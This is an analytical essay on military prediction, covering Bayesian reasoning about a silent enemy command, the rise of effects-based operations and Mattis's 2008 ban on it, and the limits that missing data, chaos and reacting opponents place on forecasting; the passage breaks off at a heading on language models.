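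By any test of communications, this command was working. It held a meeting, reached a decision and sent out orders, but those orders helped the Americans. Warden's idea of paralysis doesn't clearly cover a leadership that can act but misunderstands the war, though Boyd's theory describes that condition well. An attacker who saw only the troop movements could have read them as confusion, a clever maneuver or evidence of a healthy command.

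The records also show that the two sides disagreed about who had won in 1991. The Pentagon's final report, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, called it "one of the fastest and most complete victories in military history". Saddam thought he had done well, because he had fought the United States and its allies and stayed in power. An American planner trying to influence Saddam would have been wrong to assume that the war had taught him to fear another.

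Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he could remember using a telephone only twice since March 1990, and that he relied on couriers and personal meetings. His absence from intercepted calls would therefore have revealed little about whether his government was still working.

Captured records and prisoner interviews also have faults. Iraqi officials often lied to Saddam about how well things were going, so a document from his office may contain those lies. Officers in American custody had reason to blame their dead or captured leader for the defeat. The records also arrive too late to help, because the attacker has to occupy the enemy's capital to get them.

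### How much silence proves

Suppose an attacker has bombed an enemy's headquarters and now hears nothing from it. The command may be paralyzed, or it may be intact and hiding. Before listening, the attacker thinks the two equally likely. A paralyzed command would be silent 90 percent of the time, since a few officers might still get a message out. A hiding one would be silent 60 percent of the time, because it must sometimes transmit in order to control its forces. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any others:

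P(paralyzed, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

If 100 of 200 enemy commands were paralyzed and the other 100 were hiding, the attacker would hear nothing from 90 of the paralyzed ones and 60 of the hiding ones. Of those 150 silent commands, 90 are paralyzed, which is 60 percent. Silence therefore raises the estimated chance that a command is paralyzed only from 50 percent to 60, because a careful enemy is usually silent too.

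Hearing a message would be more informative than silence. Of the 50 commands that would transmit, 10 are paralyzed and 40 are hiding, so a single message would lower the probability of paralysis to 20 percent.

Further silent days may add little evidence of paralysis, because a commander who has ordered radio silence today will probably keep the order in force tomorrow. If each day were an independent test, two silent days would raise the probability of paralysis to 69 percent and three to 77 percent. But if the 60 percent describes commanders who decide at the start to stay off the air for the whole week, seven silent days are no stronger evidence than one.

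According to GAO, Iraq launched about five Scud missiles a day for the first ten days of the 1991 Gulf War and then about one a day, while coalition aircraft hunted for the mobile launchers. Both the Pentagon and the Air Power Survey credited the hunt with suppressing the launches. But the rate rose again to three a day in the last week, and GAO found no consistent relation between daily launches and the number of aircraft sent to prevent them. Nobody has confirmed that aircraft destroyed a single mobile launcher. The hunt may have contributed to the lull, but Iraq could still fire missiles.

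After some early resistance, Iraqi pilots fled to Iran or left their aircraft in shelters and civilian areas. The coalition soon flew almost without opposition in the air, yet 313 of Iraq's 724 fixed-wing aircraft were still intact and inside the country when the war ended. During those six weeks, an air force that would not fly suited the coalition's purposes as well as a paralyzed one. The difference mattered afterwards, because enough aircraft had survived to threaten Iraq's neighbors.

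### Deception, delay and the wish for success

The enemy can learn what the attacker is listening for. If a hiding commander tightens discipline until his headquarters is silent 90 percent of the time, as often as a paralyzed one, then hearing silence leaves the estimated probability of paralysis at 50 percent. If his headquarters were silent 95 percent of the time, that silence would count slightly against paralysis, since frightened officers in a broken command might call for orders on any radio they could find. Serbian forces in Kosovo instead created false evidence of damage, using decoys that pilots could report as destroyed.

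An assessment that was correct when it was made becomes less reliable with delay. Suppose analysts estimate a 60 percent probability that a command is paralyzed but take three days to deliver the estimate, and half of all paralyzed commands resume control within that time. By the time the attacker reads the report, the probability that the command is still paralyzed is 30 percent. According to the Los Angeles Times, many officers complained in 1991 that target photographs and damage assessments were neither timely nor adequate.

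The attacker's hopes can affect the calculation twice. A planner who designed the attack may start out 80 percent confident that it worked, and the enemy's silence then raises his confidence to 86 percent. If he also assumes that a hiding enemy would be silent only 30 percent of the time, because he finds such patience hard to imagine, his confidence rises to 92 percent. He has the same evidence as the first attacker and his arithmetic is correct, so a colleague who wanted to correct him would have to challenge his two assumptions.

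There is some evidence that such hopes affect real assessments. GAO checked claims by manufacturers and the Defense Department and found that many were overstated or impossible to verify. People who have risked their lives or built careers on an attack tend to accept evidence that it worked and look harder for faults in evidence that it didn't, so these findings don't prove dishonesty.

### Observations that would tell more

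Silence is weak evidence of paralysis because a hiding enemy can stay silent with fairly little harm to itself. Better evidence comes from events too damaging for a working command to allow, or from actions a paralyzed one could not take. The table shows the same calculation for four observations, again with invented probabilities and even starting odds.

| Observation | If paralyzed | If hiding | Probability of paralysis afterwards |
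|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters is silent | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Reserves stay put while the front collapses | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| Neighboring units act at cross-purposes | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Reserves from several places arrive together | 5% | 50% | 9% |

A commander can keep his radios off as a trick, but few would sacrifice an army to keep up the pretense. Units getting in each other's way is even stronger evidence of paralysis, because a commander who is only hiding gains nothing from the confusion. The evidence in the last row would be the most decisive, and it counts against paralysis. Iraq's attack on Khafji was evidence of this kind, because it took planning and orders.

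Activity alone does not show that a system works. GAO estimated that Iraq fired about 151 surface-to-air missiles in the last eight days of the air campaign, and only two destroyed or damaged an aircraft. The crews were launching them without radar guidance. An analyst would have had to check whether the missiles were tracking targets, not just count launches, to see that the radar-guided defenses had largely stopped working. Guns and shoulder-fired missiles, which needed no central direction, remained dangerous to low-flying aircraft until the end.

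The table allows for only two kinds of enemy and omits two others. The meeting of 2 April 2003 shows one of these, a command that is working but badly mistaken. Like a paralyzed command, it could leave its reserves in the wrong place and its units working at cross-purposes. The other has lost its leaders, but its subordinates fight well on standing orders, so it might look healthy for weeks.

The other weakness is that nobody knows the real probabilities. Analysts would have to estimate them from past wars, which are few and very different from one another. If they can say only that a hiding enemy would be silent between 30 and 90 percent of the time, then the probability that a silent enemy is paralyzed could be anywhere from 75 percent down to 50. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 60 percent, though it may be less useful to a commander who has to decide quickly.

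How certain a commander must be that the enemy is paralyzed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that advancing would cause 10,000 casualties if the enemy were only hiding and none if he were paralyzed, while waiting for more bombing would lead to 2,000 in either case. Advancing would then be better only if the probability of paralysis were above 80 percent. Enemy units working at cross-purposes would be strong enough evidence to justify an advance, though silence alone would not. In 1991 the coalition's staff overstated the destruction of the Republican Guard's tanks by a factor of two or more, and its troops still won in four days because they were so much stronger. The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that an army with a smaller advantage would have less room for such an error.

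## Effects-based planning and the dispute over prediction

Planners who use effects-based operations (EBO) have to predict what an attack will do, including how the enemy will behave afterwards. The method had spread from one bombing plan into the manuals for joint operations by August 2008, when General James Mattis of the Marine Corps banned it from US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed ideas for all the services. Mattis thought nobody could make such predictions reliably.

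### From a bombing plan to a general method

Deptula recalled in *The Assault on EBO* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) that his first attack plan for the Gulf War had a column labeled "effects". Planners had used Warden's rings to decide where to look for targets, and under effects-based operations (EBO) they also had to state what hitting a target was supposed to change.

In effects-based planning, an *action*, such as bombing a power station, has the *direct effect* of stopping the station from generating power. This leads to one or more *indirect effects*, such as radars losing power, which are supposed to change the enemy's *behavior*. The planner starts with the desired behavior and works backward to the action. *Improvisation Won't Do It* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) gives an example from 1991, when attacks on Iraq's grid shut down its air defenses with far less effort than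 destroying every radar, missile battery and gun would have taken. The example makes the method look slightly more effective than it was, because coalition aircraft also bombed the air defenses themselves.

Advocates soon wanted to use effects-based operations (EBO) for more than bombing. Deptula proposed in 2001 that EBO become the foundation of American security strategy. *Thinking Effects* (2002), by Mann, Endersby and Searle, presented it as a method for all the services, and the book's foreword argued that doctrine written for total victory did not suit a world of continuing struggles between and within states. A briefing slide, DAML's *Effects Based Operations and Operational Net Assessment* (2002), defined EBO as a process for obtaining a desired strategic outcome through the full range of military and nonmilitary capabilities, which would include trade embargoes and radio broadcasts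 as well as bombing.

The term "effects" did not appear in the 1995 edition of the joint planning manual, but it appeared 124 times in the 2006 edition.

### Mapping an enemy as a system of systems

Joint Forces Command took up EBO around 2000 and added two procedures. In *system-of-systems analysis* (SoSA), analysts divided an adversary into six systems: political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information. They drew each as a network of nodes (people, places and things) joined by links (the relationships between them), then looked for links between systems. *Operational net assessment* (ONA) was the larger effort to collect this knowledge before a crisis and share it among headquarters. Planners could then match each effect they wanted with a node, an action against that node and the resources to carry it out.

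The six systems resemble Warden's rings, but nobody ranked them. A node's importance depended on its connections, so the most important node could be in any system. This approach avoided Warden's least supported claim, that importance rises toward the center, but planners needed far more information because they had no ranking to guide them.

According to the slide, the premise of the whole effort was that the more Americans knew about the adversary, the surroundings and themselves, the more precisely they could produce the effects they wanted and the less they risked unintended ones. In a 2003 primer, the command went further and claimed that SoSA could force an adversary to choose only among options the United States made available.

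Effects-based planning assumes that planners can predict how an attack on one part of a system will affect the rest. This is plausible for pumps and power lines, but the map of the enemy system used the same symbols for people. A pipeline between two refineries and a friendship between two ministers both appear as a line between two dots. An engineer can calculate the effects of closing the pipeline, but nobody can calculate the effects of ending the friendship.

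### A chain of five links

Marine Colonel Allan Bacon told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that planners must consider second-, third- and even fourth-order effects. A hypothetical case shows how a longer chain of effects makes a plan less likely to work. A coalition wants a government to withdraw its troops from a disputed island, and the coalition's planners propose an embargo on the country's ore. They give each link between the embargo and the withdrawal an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others.

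| What has to happen | Chance that the chain has held so far |
|---|---|
| Shipping companies obey the embargo, so the ore stays in port | 80% |
| The mining company loses most of its income | 64% |
| Its owners blame the occupation of the island, not the coalition | 51% |
| The owners press the president to withdraw | 41% |
| The president gives in | 33% |

The whole five-step plan works about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although each step has an 80 percent chance of working. For the plan to work 80 percent of the time, each step would have to work nearly 96 percent of the time.

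Better knowledge of the physical links would not help much if the human links are weaker. Suppose the first two links each hold 95 percent of the time, and the last three, which depend on what people think and decide, each hold 60 percent of the time. The plan then works 19 percent of the time. Perfect knowledge of shipping and mining would raise that only to 22 percent.

The result also depends on the assumption that the links are independent. If each link holds 80 percent of the time but they tend to hold or fail together, the whole plan's chance of success could be as high as 80 percent. It could be as low as zero if the conditions that favor one link undermine another. For example, an embargo harsh enough to ruin the mining company might make its owners too angry to blame their own government.

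Advocates had two sensible answers to this arithmetic. One was to run several chains at once. Three independent chains like this one would give a 70 percent chance that at least one works. But if all the chains end with the same president, adding more can't raise the chance of success above the 80 percent assigned to him.

Watching each link and responding when it fails works better. If planners notice every failure and get one more try with the same chance of success, each link holds 96 percent of the time and the plan works 82 percent of the time. Their forecasts are no better than before, so the whole gain, from 33 percent to 82, comes from correcting mistakes. For this to work, planners must be able to see that a link has failed, which is hard when the link is a change of mind, and the enemy must leave them time for another attempt.

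### Millennium Challenge 2002

Joint Forces Command tried out its ideas in Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise in July and August 2002. It combined computer simulations with live forces, involved about 13,500 people and cost around $250 million. The American side, Blue, planned with EBO and ONA. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf region.

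Van Riper assumed that Blue would listen to his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When Blue's fleet approached and demanded his surrender, he attacked first, using missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded sixteen American ships sunk.

The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. They then told Red to leave air defenses where Blue could destroy them, and restricted Red's attacks on arriving American troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through and complained that the organizers had scripted the outcome. Officials denied this. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that restoring the ships gave the military nearly two more weeks of useful experiment instead of leaving everyone idle. But the command's own later report acknowledged that the controllers had limited Red's freedom to the point that the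 end state was scripted.

Pace's defense is reasonable, since thousands of people had gathered to practice and would have learned little if the exercise had ended on its first day. But it covers only the decision to restore the ships. Once the controllers had told Red how to behave, Blue's success could not be evidence that Blue had understood an opponent that was free to choose its own actions, which was the most important thing to demonstrate about EBO.

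The opening attack is also weaker evidence against EBO than its critics sometimes suggest. A fleet using any doctrine might have been surprised, and a simulation can misjudge how well ships defend themselves. Van Riper was also not neutral, since he had campaigned against such ideas since the 1990s. However, his attack did show how an opponent who guesses what the other side is measuring can withhold that information.

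### Lebanon, 2006

On 12 July 2006, Hezbollah fighters attacked an Israeli border patrol, killing three soldiers and abducting two. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and later sent in ground troops. Hezbollah kept firing rockets into northern Israel until a ceasefire on 14 August.

Mattis made this war his main example of the harm EBO could do. He relied heavily on *We Were Caught Unprepared* (Matthews 2008), a study from the US Army's Combined Arms Center. According to Matthews, supporters of EBO in the Israeli military had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical systems could completely immobilize an enemy, with little need for ground troops. This belief is close to Warden's idea of strategic paralysis. Amiram Levin, an Israeli general, called the doctrine "a completely mistaken concept that could not succeed".

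Other evidence supports part of this criticism. In *Israeli Lessons on Hybrid War* (2009), an Israeli officer named Brun said the military's operating concept used unclear terms and could not work against a non-state enemy. Amir Kulick, a researcher at the Israeli institute INSS, argued that Hezbollah had long expected Israel to rely on precision firepower and had planned to keep hitting Israel's home front for as long as possible despite heavy bombardment.

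But Brun described other failures that had little to do with EBO. The army had trained less in combining infantry, armor and artillery, and had lost the skill, mainly at the brigade and division levels. It had neglected to update its major war plans. Good intelligence about Hezbollah never reached the soldiers who needed it, and the ground forces advanced on such a narrow front that Hezbollah could concentrate against them.

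In *A Misapplied and Overextended Example*, Henriksen (2012) argued that Mattis's sources did not support his conclusion. One source, by the Israeli scholar Avi Kober, lists nine causes of Israel's poor performance, including years of police work in the Palestinian territories, a centralized supply system, weak generals and inexperienced politicians. Another is the report of the Winograd Commission, the official Israeli inquiry. The commission found that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had made up his mind hastily, without asking for a detailed military plan, and that Defense Minister Amir Peretz did not understand the basic principles of using force for political ends. Henriksen also interviewed Giora Eiland, who had led Israel's National Security Council until shortly before the war. Eiland told him that "EBO was not the problem" and that the government had decided to attack first and work out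 its next steps later.

The witnesses have interests in the dispute. Dan Halutz, the air force general who led the Israeli military, told Henriksen that Israel had adapted only parts of EBO. Eyal Ben-Reuven, a ground commander, said Halutz had told Olmert that he could fight from the air without ground forces, but Halutz denied this. Matthews wrote for the US Army, and Henriksen was working at a US Air Force institute. But Lambeth (2012) also blamed top leaders for setting goals that no acceptable use of force could have achieved, for their choice of strategy, and for promises that raised public expectations too high.

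The inquiry's findings make EBO a contributing cause at most. Planners using EBO are supposed to start from the result they want, and Israel's leaders had not settled on one. But if advocates explain every failure by saying that someone did not really apply the method, no failure can count against it. The belief that bombing could immobilize Hezbollah was a prediction, and it was wrong. Halutz said he aimed to make Hezbollah think ten times before another such attack, and he may have come closer to achieving that. The border stayed mostly quiet until October 2023, but nobody can say how much of the quiet came from the bombing.

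### Mattis's objections

Mattis took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007. On 14 August 2008 he sent it a memorandum with five pages of guidance, which Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations* (2008) reproduces. He wrote that the command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of effects-based operations (EBO), operational net assessment (ONA) and system-of-systems analysis (SoSA). In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, Mattis combined several objections that need separate answers.

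He thought EBO required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could have, and that this led headquarters to demand information endlessly. He also thought enemies were intelligent and had free will, so they would respond in ways the planner had not foreseen. He argued that every war has an infinite number of variables, and that this makes accurate prediction scientifically impossible.

His other two complaints were that EBO moved decisions up to large headquarters, where staffs spent their time on analysis while commanders in the field waited for direction, and that its vocabulary confused people. He cited a finding that thousands of Israeli officers could not understand the terms they were supposed to act on.

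Mattis instead wanted *mission-type orders*, in which a commander states the task and its purpose and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Van Riper illustrated the idea with an order to seize a bridge so that the enemy could not move south. A subordinate who knows the purpose will also watch for a ford or barges nearby.

Mattis still accepted EBO for what he called closed systems, such as power grids, road networks and railways, and kept the analysis of nodes for choosing targets. He also credited it with making officers think about the consequences of their actions and with improving assessment after an attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told a symposium that EBO was a "sound approach" for taking down a power grid but had no place in "real war".

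The line between closed systems and real war is less clear than Mattis made it. A power grid behaves like a closed system for the first hours after an attack, because electricity follows known physical laws. After that, people find ways around the loss, as Ukrainians did. His exception therefore fits the direct effect of an attack better than the later effects, even when the target is a power station.

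His point about infinite variables is also weaker than it sounds. A balloon contains an enormous number of molecules, yet its pressure is easy to predict. Having many variables prevents prediction only when small, unnoticed differences grow into large ones. Justin Kelly and David Kilcullen had made a better version of the argument in the Australian Army Journal in 2004, and Mattis quoted them. They described war as a complex adaptive system, one whose parts keep changing in response to each other and so do not settle into a stable pattern that a planner could learn. They thought the aims of EBO were laudable but perhaps unachievable, especially on land, and dismissed the hope of predicting, let alone managing, second- and third-order consequences as an illusion.

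### The airmen's replies

Deptula replied that he did not recognize the version of EBO Mattis had attacked, and he compared Mattis's order to book burning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he had told an earlier workshop that EBO was "not a process" but a way of thinking, and that it should not become a set of procedures. He believed the Joint Forces Command staff had turned it into a checklist of dozens of steps.

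The Air Force colonels P. Mason Carpenter and William Andrews defended EBO, which they considered proven in the Gulf War and in Kosovo. They blamed Joint Forces Command for tying a useful concept to computer models that could not deliver the promised predictability. They pointed out that Air Force doctrine already described war as a clash of complex adaptive systems in which cause and effect are hard to trace. They thought EBO suited mission-type orders, since both begin with a clear purpose, and that commanders micromanage because modern communications make it tempting. Mattis had argued that precision strikes alone were ineffective in 1991, 1999 and 2003. Carpenter and Andrews replied that this was an unfair standard because nobody fights with only one instrument. They wanted the services to agree on common definitions, separate EBO from SoSA and ONA, and teach officers EBO's limits.

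Jeffrey Hukill, a retired Air Force officer, made this case most carefully in *Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009). He quoted the manuals to show that they contained no promise of certainty. According to one Air Force manual, anticipating outcomes could "never be a perfect science in a world of complex systems". He also admitted that advocates shared the blame. They had offered competing definitions for more than a decade, and the Air Force had objected to ONA and SoSA mostly in doctrine meetings and academic settings, where few others noticed.

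Tomislav Ruby replied to Mattis in the journal Parameters. In the opening, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Parameters Autumn 2008 Issue* (2008), he welcomed the scrutiny but argued that no individual can kill a concept and that planners would keep using this one. Both claims may be true whether or not the concept's predictions are accurate.

### Is there anything left to predict?

Van Riper thought Warden and Deptula had been right to make targeting officers consider whole systems, and that the version from Joint Forces Command had done the most damage. But he saw nothing new in the word "effects", because officers had always started from ends. He mocked manuals in which the task "defeat the attack" became the effect "the attack defeated". The naval historian Milan Vego had argued in 2006 that the new layer of effects blurred the connection between a commander's objectives and the tasks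 meant to achieve them, and that treating an enemy as nodes and links left out the human side of war.

If EBO means only thinking about results before acting, Mattis agreed with it, and the military did not need a new name for it. Defenders who mean choosing an action for what it will lead to three or four steps later need planners to predict how people will behave, which the critics doubted anyone could do.

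Defenders of effects-based planning can still argue, more modestly, that a commander does not need an accurate prediction to make a better choice. If one plan works a third of the time and another works a tenth of the time with the same resources, the first is better, even though it will probably fail. Mission-type orders also involve prediction, since an officer who orders a bridge seized is predicting that its loss will stop the enemy. But that prediction involves fewer steps, and a subordinate who discovers a nearby ford can adjust on the spot without waiting for headquarters to revise its model of the enemy.

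Mattis's objections therefore differ in how much they threaten the method:

| Objection | What it concerns | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Unattainable knowledge | Partly practice, partly prediction itself | Better intelligence, though not about decisions the enemy has yet to make |
| Adaptive enemies | Prediction itself | Short chains, quick feedback and alternatives |
| Complex systems | Prediction itself, more for societies than for grids | Forecasting only where small errors stay small |
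| Centralization | Staff practice | Leaving decisions to subordinates |
| Confusing language | Staff practice | Plainer terms |

Adaptation is the hardest objection to answer, because an enemy who learns of a prediction can deliberately make it false. Better models would have to overcome this problem, which Mattis believed no amount of technology would change. The Hungarian officer Jobbágy (2009), in *From Effects-Based Operations to Effects-Based Force*, reached a similar conclusion from Clausewitz's idea of friction, the chance and difficulty that separate real war from war on paper. He argued that each result in war usually has several causes, and that the further a result is from its cause, the more other factors intervene. He wanted armies to put more effort into learning and adapting than into planning particular effects.

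The complaints about staff work are easier to address than the others, but they are partly related to them. A headquarters that believes it can foresee the results of an action has less reason to let a captain change the plan. Overconfidence about prediction can therefore cause the centralization that Mattis disliked, and the defenders were too quick to treat that centralization as only a matter of leadership.

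Officers who used EBO reported mixed results. In *Live on EBO*, in Armed Forces Journal, an Army planner wrote that he found it useful at US Pacific Command for rewriting war plans and assessing relief work after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. In Iraq, where he served with the 101st Airborne Division in 2005 and 2006, he found that events moved faster than the staff could assess them, and that EBO did not suit small units at all. His account fits the arithmetic of the chain, since a slow staff may not notice a failed link in time to try again.

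Rivalry between the services made the argument angrier. The same history in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which the Air Force's own association publishes, presents Mattis's order as an attempt to protect the ground forces' budgets and standing. Army colonel Gary Cheek reported that many senior Army leaders saw EBO as a way to channel money to the Air Force. Neither motive, even if real, affects whether anyone can predict an enemy's behavior.

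### Where the idea survives

The ban applied only to Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon abolished in 2011. Joint manuals continued to use the word "effects" for desired outcomes. By 2013 the Air Force was preparing a new doctrine document that endorsed an "effects-based approach to operations". The document described the approach as a way of thinking and left out the modeling procedures. It even allowed that destroying the enemy's army might sometimes be the right way to produce the effect a commander wanted. The Air Force kept the approach in its 2016 doctrine on operations and planning.

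Chinese officers developed a related idea after studying America's wars of the 1990s. Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND, an American research organization, drew on Chinese military writing to describe it in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018). In this view, modern war is a contest between *operational systems*, the networks of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies with which each side fights. A side wins by making the other's system stop working as a whole, without having to destroy all its forces. Engstrom found four aims: disrupting the flow of information, damaging essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, breaking up the structure that connects them, and slowing the cycle in which a force finds a target, strikes it and checks the result.

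Chinese system destruction warfare clearly resembles Warden's model, but Engstrom described it as aimed mainly at an enemy's armed forces, while four of Warden's five rings contain targets other than fielded forces. Fewer steps therefore separate an attack from its intended effect. A planner has to predict that a missile battery without radar data will miss, which is safer than predicting that a government without electricity will surrender. Mattis might have accepted some of this as targeting, although people in a military network also improvise when it fails.

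Chinese interest has continued. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a 2021 concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese commanders want to use large amounts of data and artificial intelligence to quickly find and strike weak points in the American operational system. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has not tested the concept in combat.

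## Could much better modeling make an enemy predictable?

Mattis thought no technology would let a headquarters predict an intelligent enemy. He wrote that in 2008, long before computer programs could imitate a particular person's survey answers or compete with professional forecasters. Whether he is still right depends on why predictions fail. There are four main reasons, and all of them could upset the plan to end an occupation by embargoing a country's ore:

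| Why the prediction fails | How it could happen to the embargo |
|---|---|
| Missing data | The planners don't know that customers have already paid the mining company for next year's ore |
| A weak model | The planners have the facts but wrongly assume that the owners will blame the occupation |
| Chaotic growth of small errors | An adviser catches a cold and misses one meeting, and the president hears only the other side |
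| A reacting opponent | The president learns of the plan and takes over the company before its owners can complain |

A more intelligent planner is most likely to succeed when the problem is a weak model, because the facts are available and only the reasoning is wrong. It can also infer some missing facts from known ones. Chaos and a reacting opponent are harder to overcome by thinking, though an attacker can sometimes find a plan that avoids them.

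### Missing data and weak models

The Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that sociologists ran in 2017, tested how well rich data and clever methods can predict people's lives. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child. Competitors received the data collected up to age nine and, for half of the families, six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. They had to predict these outcomes for other families. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) reports that the organizers held back 1,591 families for the final test.

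All 160 models that teams submitted did poorly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The organizers scored them with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average for everybody. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) puts the best scores at around 0.2 for several of the outcomes. At that score, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple formula with four variables picked by an expert did nearly as well as the winners.

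Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). Complicated models still added little to a formula that used a single variable, raising R² by 0.01 for the median outcome and by 0.06 among the most predictable tenth. The researchers used standard methods and leave open whether newer ones would do better.

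A weak model could explain these results, and so could missing data. To learn more, researchers chose 45 of the families for long interviews, including those whose children's grades the best model in the competition had predicted least accurately. They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. One reason is that the outcomes came six years after the last data. A file that ended at age nine could not include a parent's illness or a new friend at age 12, so even a far more intelligent reader could not learn about them from it.

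Having the right data can also matter more than having a lot of it. Cantrell and colleagues cite a finding by Sivak and others that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than huge government registers did, largely because it recorded whether people intended to have children. Knowing intentions would be just as useful in war, but an enemy has good reason to hide them.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to remove the data problem in a program called Ground Truth. Some teams built simulated societies and wrote their causal rules. Other teams, who did not know the rules, studied these societies as social scientists study real ones, but with plentiful data and much more freedom to experiment. They had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen, and prescribe actions that would achieve a goal. They did this in three rounds, with more complex simulations each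 time.

Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues analyzed the results in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science* (2022) and found some evidence that a team's performance depended on how complex the society was and how well the team understood its causes, but no evidence that more data helped. In *Does big data serve policy* (2022), members of one research team thought that a computational social science useful to governments would have to tolerate more failure and uncertainty than existing institutions allow. Both conclusions are discouraging for an attacker, whose job is closest to the third task, prescribing actions. The simulated societies were also simpler than any country, and they were not trying to mislead the people studying them.

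A country is easier to predict than a child in one respect, because accidents in individual lives partly cancel out in a large group. An electricity company can forecast a city's demand without knowing who will boil a kettle. Cantrell and colleagues saw a small version of this effect, with a median R² of 0.06 for measures that combined several survey answers and 0.02 for the rest. Averaging helps a planner estimate how many people will leave a city after a blackout, but not what one president will decide.

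### How far ahead chaos lets anyone see

In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially, so two starting points that look identical lead to very different results. A forecaster can still predict such a system for a while. The length of time, called the horizon, is roughly:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here T is the horizon and δ (delta) is the error in measuring the starting state. Δ (capital delta) is the largest error the forecaster can accept, λ (lambda) is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, even much better measurement extends the horizon only modestly.

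Suppose that errors double every two days. Then λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. If the starting error is a thousandth of the acceptable one, the horizon is:

T = ln(1,000) / 0.35 ≈ 20 days

Each additional 20 days on the horizon requires measuring a thousand times more accurately. Extending it to about 40 days therefore takes a thousand times the original accuracy, and extending it to 60 days takes a million times.

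The research group AI Impacts worked through a smaller case in *You can't predict a game of pinball*. Each time the ball hits a disk, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times (5¹²) and is as large as the disk. Launching the ball a thousand times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable.

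Weather is the best-studied chaotic system, and meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. The formula overstates the gain from better modeling here because the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions for twice-daily forecasts throughout 2020 so that GraphCast's forecasts better matched the real weather. This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

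They made these adjustments knowing what weather had followed, and it is still unclear whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast. When they put the same conditions into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so much of the improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. The study gives good reason to doubt that two weeks is a hard limit, but it hasn't yet led to better forecasts for the month ahead.

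Some predictions remain possible even beyond the horizon. We can predict that next July in London will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a given day. Political events may be similar. On 9 November 1989 an East German official, Günter Schabowski, misread his notes at a press conference and announced that citizens could cross the border immediately. Crowds gathered, and the guards opened the Berlin Wall that night. A careful observer might have predicted that the regime was in serious trouble, but not that it would lose control of the border that evening because of a muddled answer.

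Nobody has measured λ for a government, and it may not have a single value. Many small disturbances in a society die out, because laws, habits and salaries pull people back to what they were doing. Others grow, especially when a government is divided or crowds are already in the streets. An attack tends to create those conditions, so it may make an enemy harder to predict just when the attacker most needs predictions.

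### When the opponent reacts

Unlike the weather, an enemy may learn that someone is trying to predict it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them together. If the coins match, the first player wins a penny from the second. If they differ, the second player wins. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability *p*. A first player who always shows heads wins, on average per round:

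*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

If the second player shows heads 60 percent of the time, the first can win an average of a fifth of a penny per round. If the second shows heads exactly half the time, the first player wins nothing on average, whatever the first player does. Even a perfect model of the second player wouldn't help then, because it would correctly predict that heads and tails are equally likely.

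People are bad at choosing randomly. In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Laboratories built simple machines that beat human players at matching pennies by finding patterns in their choices, and a modern AI system would find far more. But a player who tosses the coin to decide between heads and tails leaves no pattern to find.

Randomizing protects an opponent less well when its options are not equally good. Suppose a defender can send supplies by a good road, which delivers 100 tons, or a bad one, which delivers 40. An attacker can block either road but not both. If the attacker can predict the choice, nothing arrives. The defender does best by choosing at random for each trip, taking the good road two times in seven on average. An average of about 29 tons per trip then gets through, whichever road the attacker blocks. This makes the attacker's predictions useless, but the defender still loses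 71 percent of what the good road could carry in peacetime.

In some contests, randomness gives no protection. A beginner who picks chess moves by rolling dice is hard to predict, but a grandmaster will almost certainly win, because the grandmaster can wait to see each move and then respond well to it. Randomness does protect a player in matching pennies, where the opponent has to choose without seeing the player's choice and the right choice depends on it. War contains both kinds of situation, so an enemy's unpredictability is an obstacle only where the attacker's best action depends on what the enemy does next.

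### Language models that imitate people

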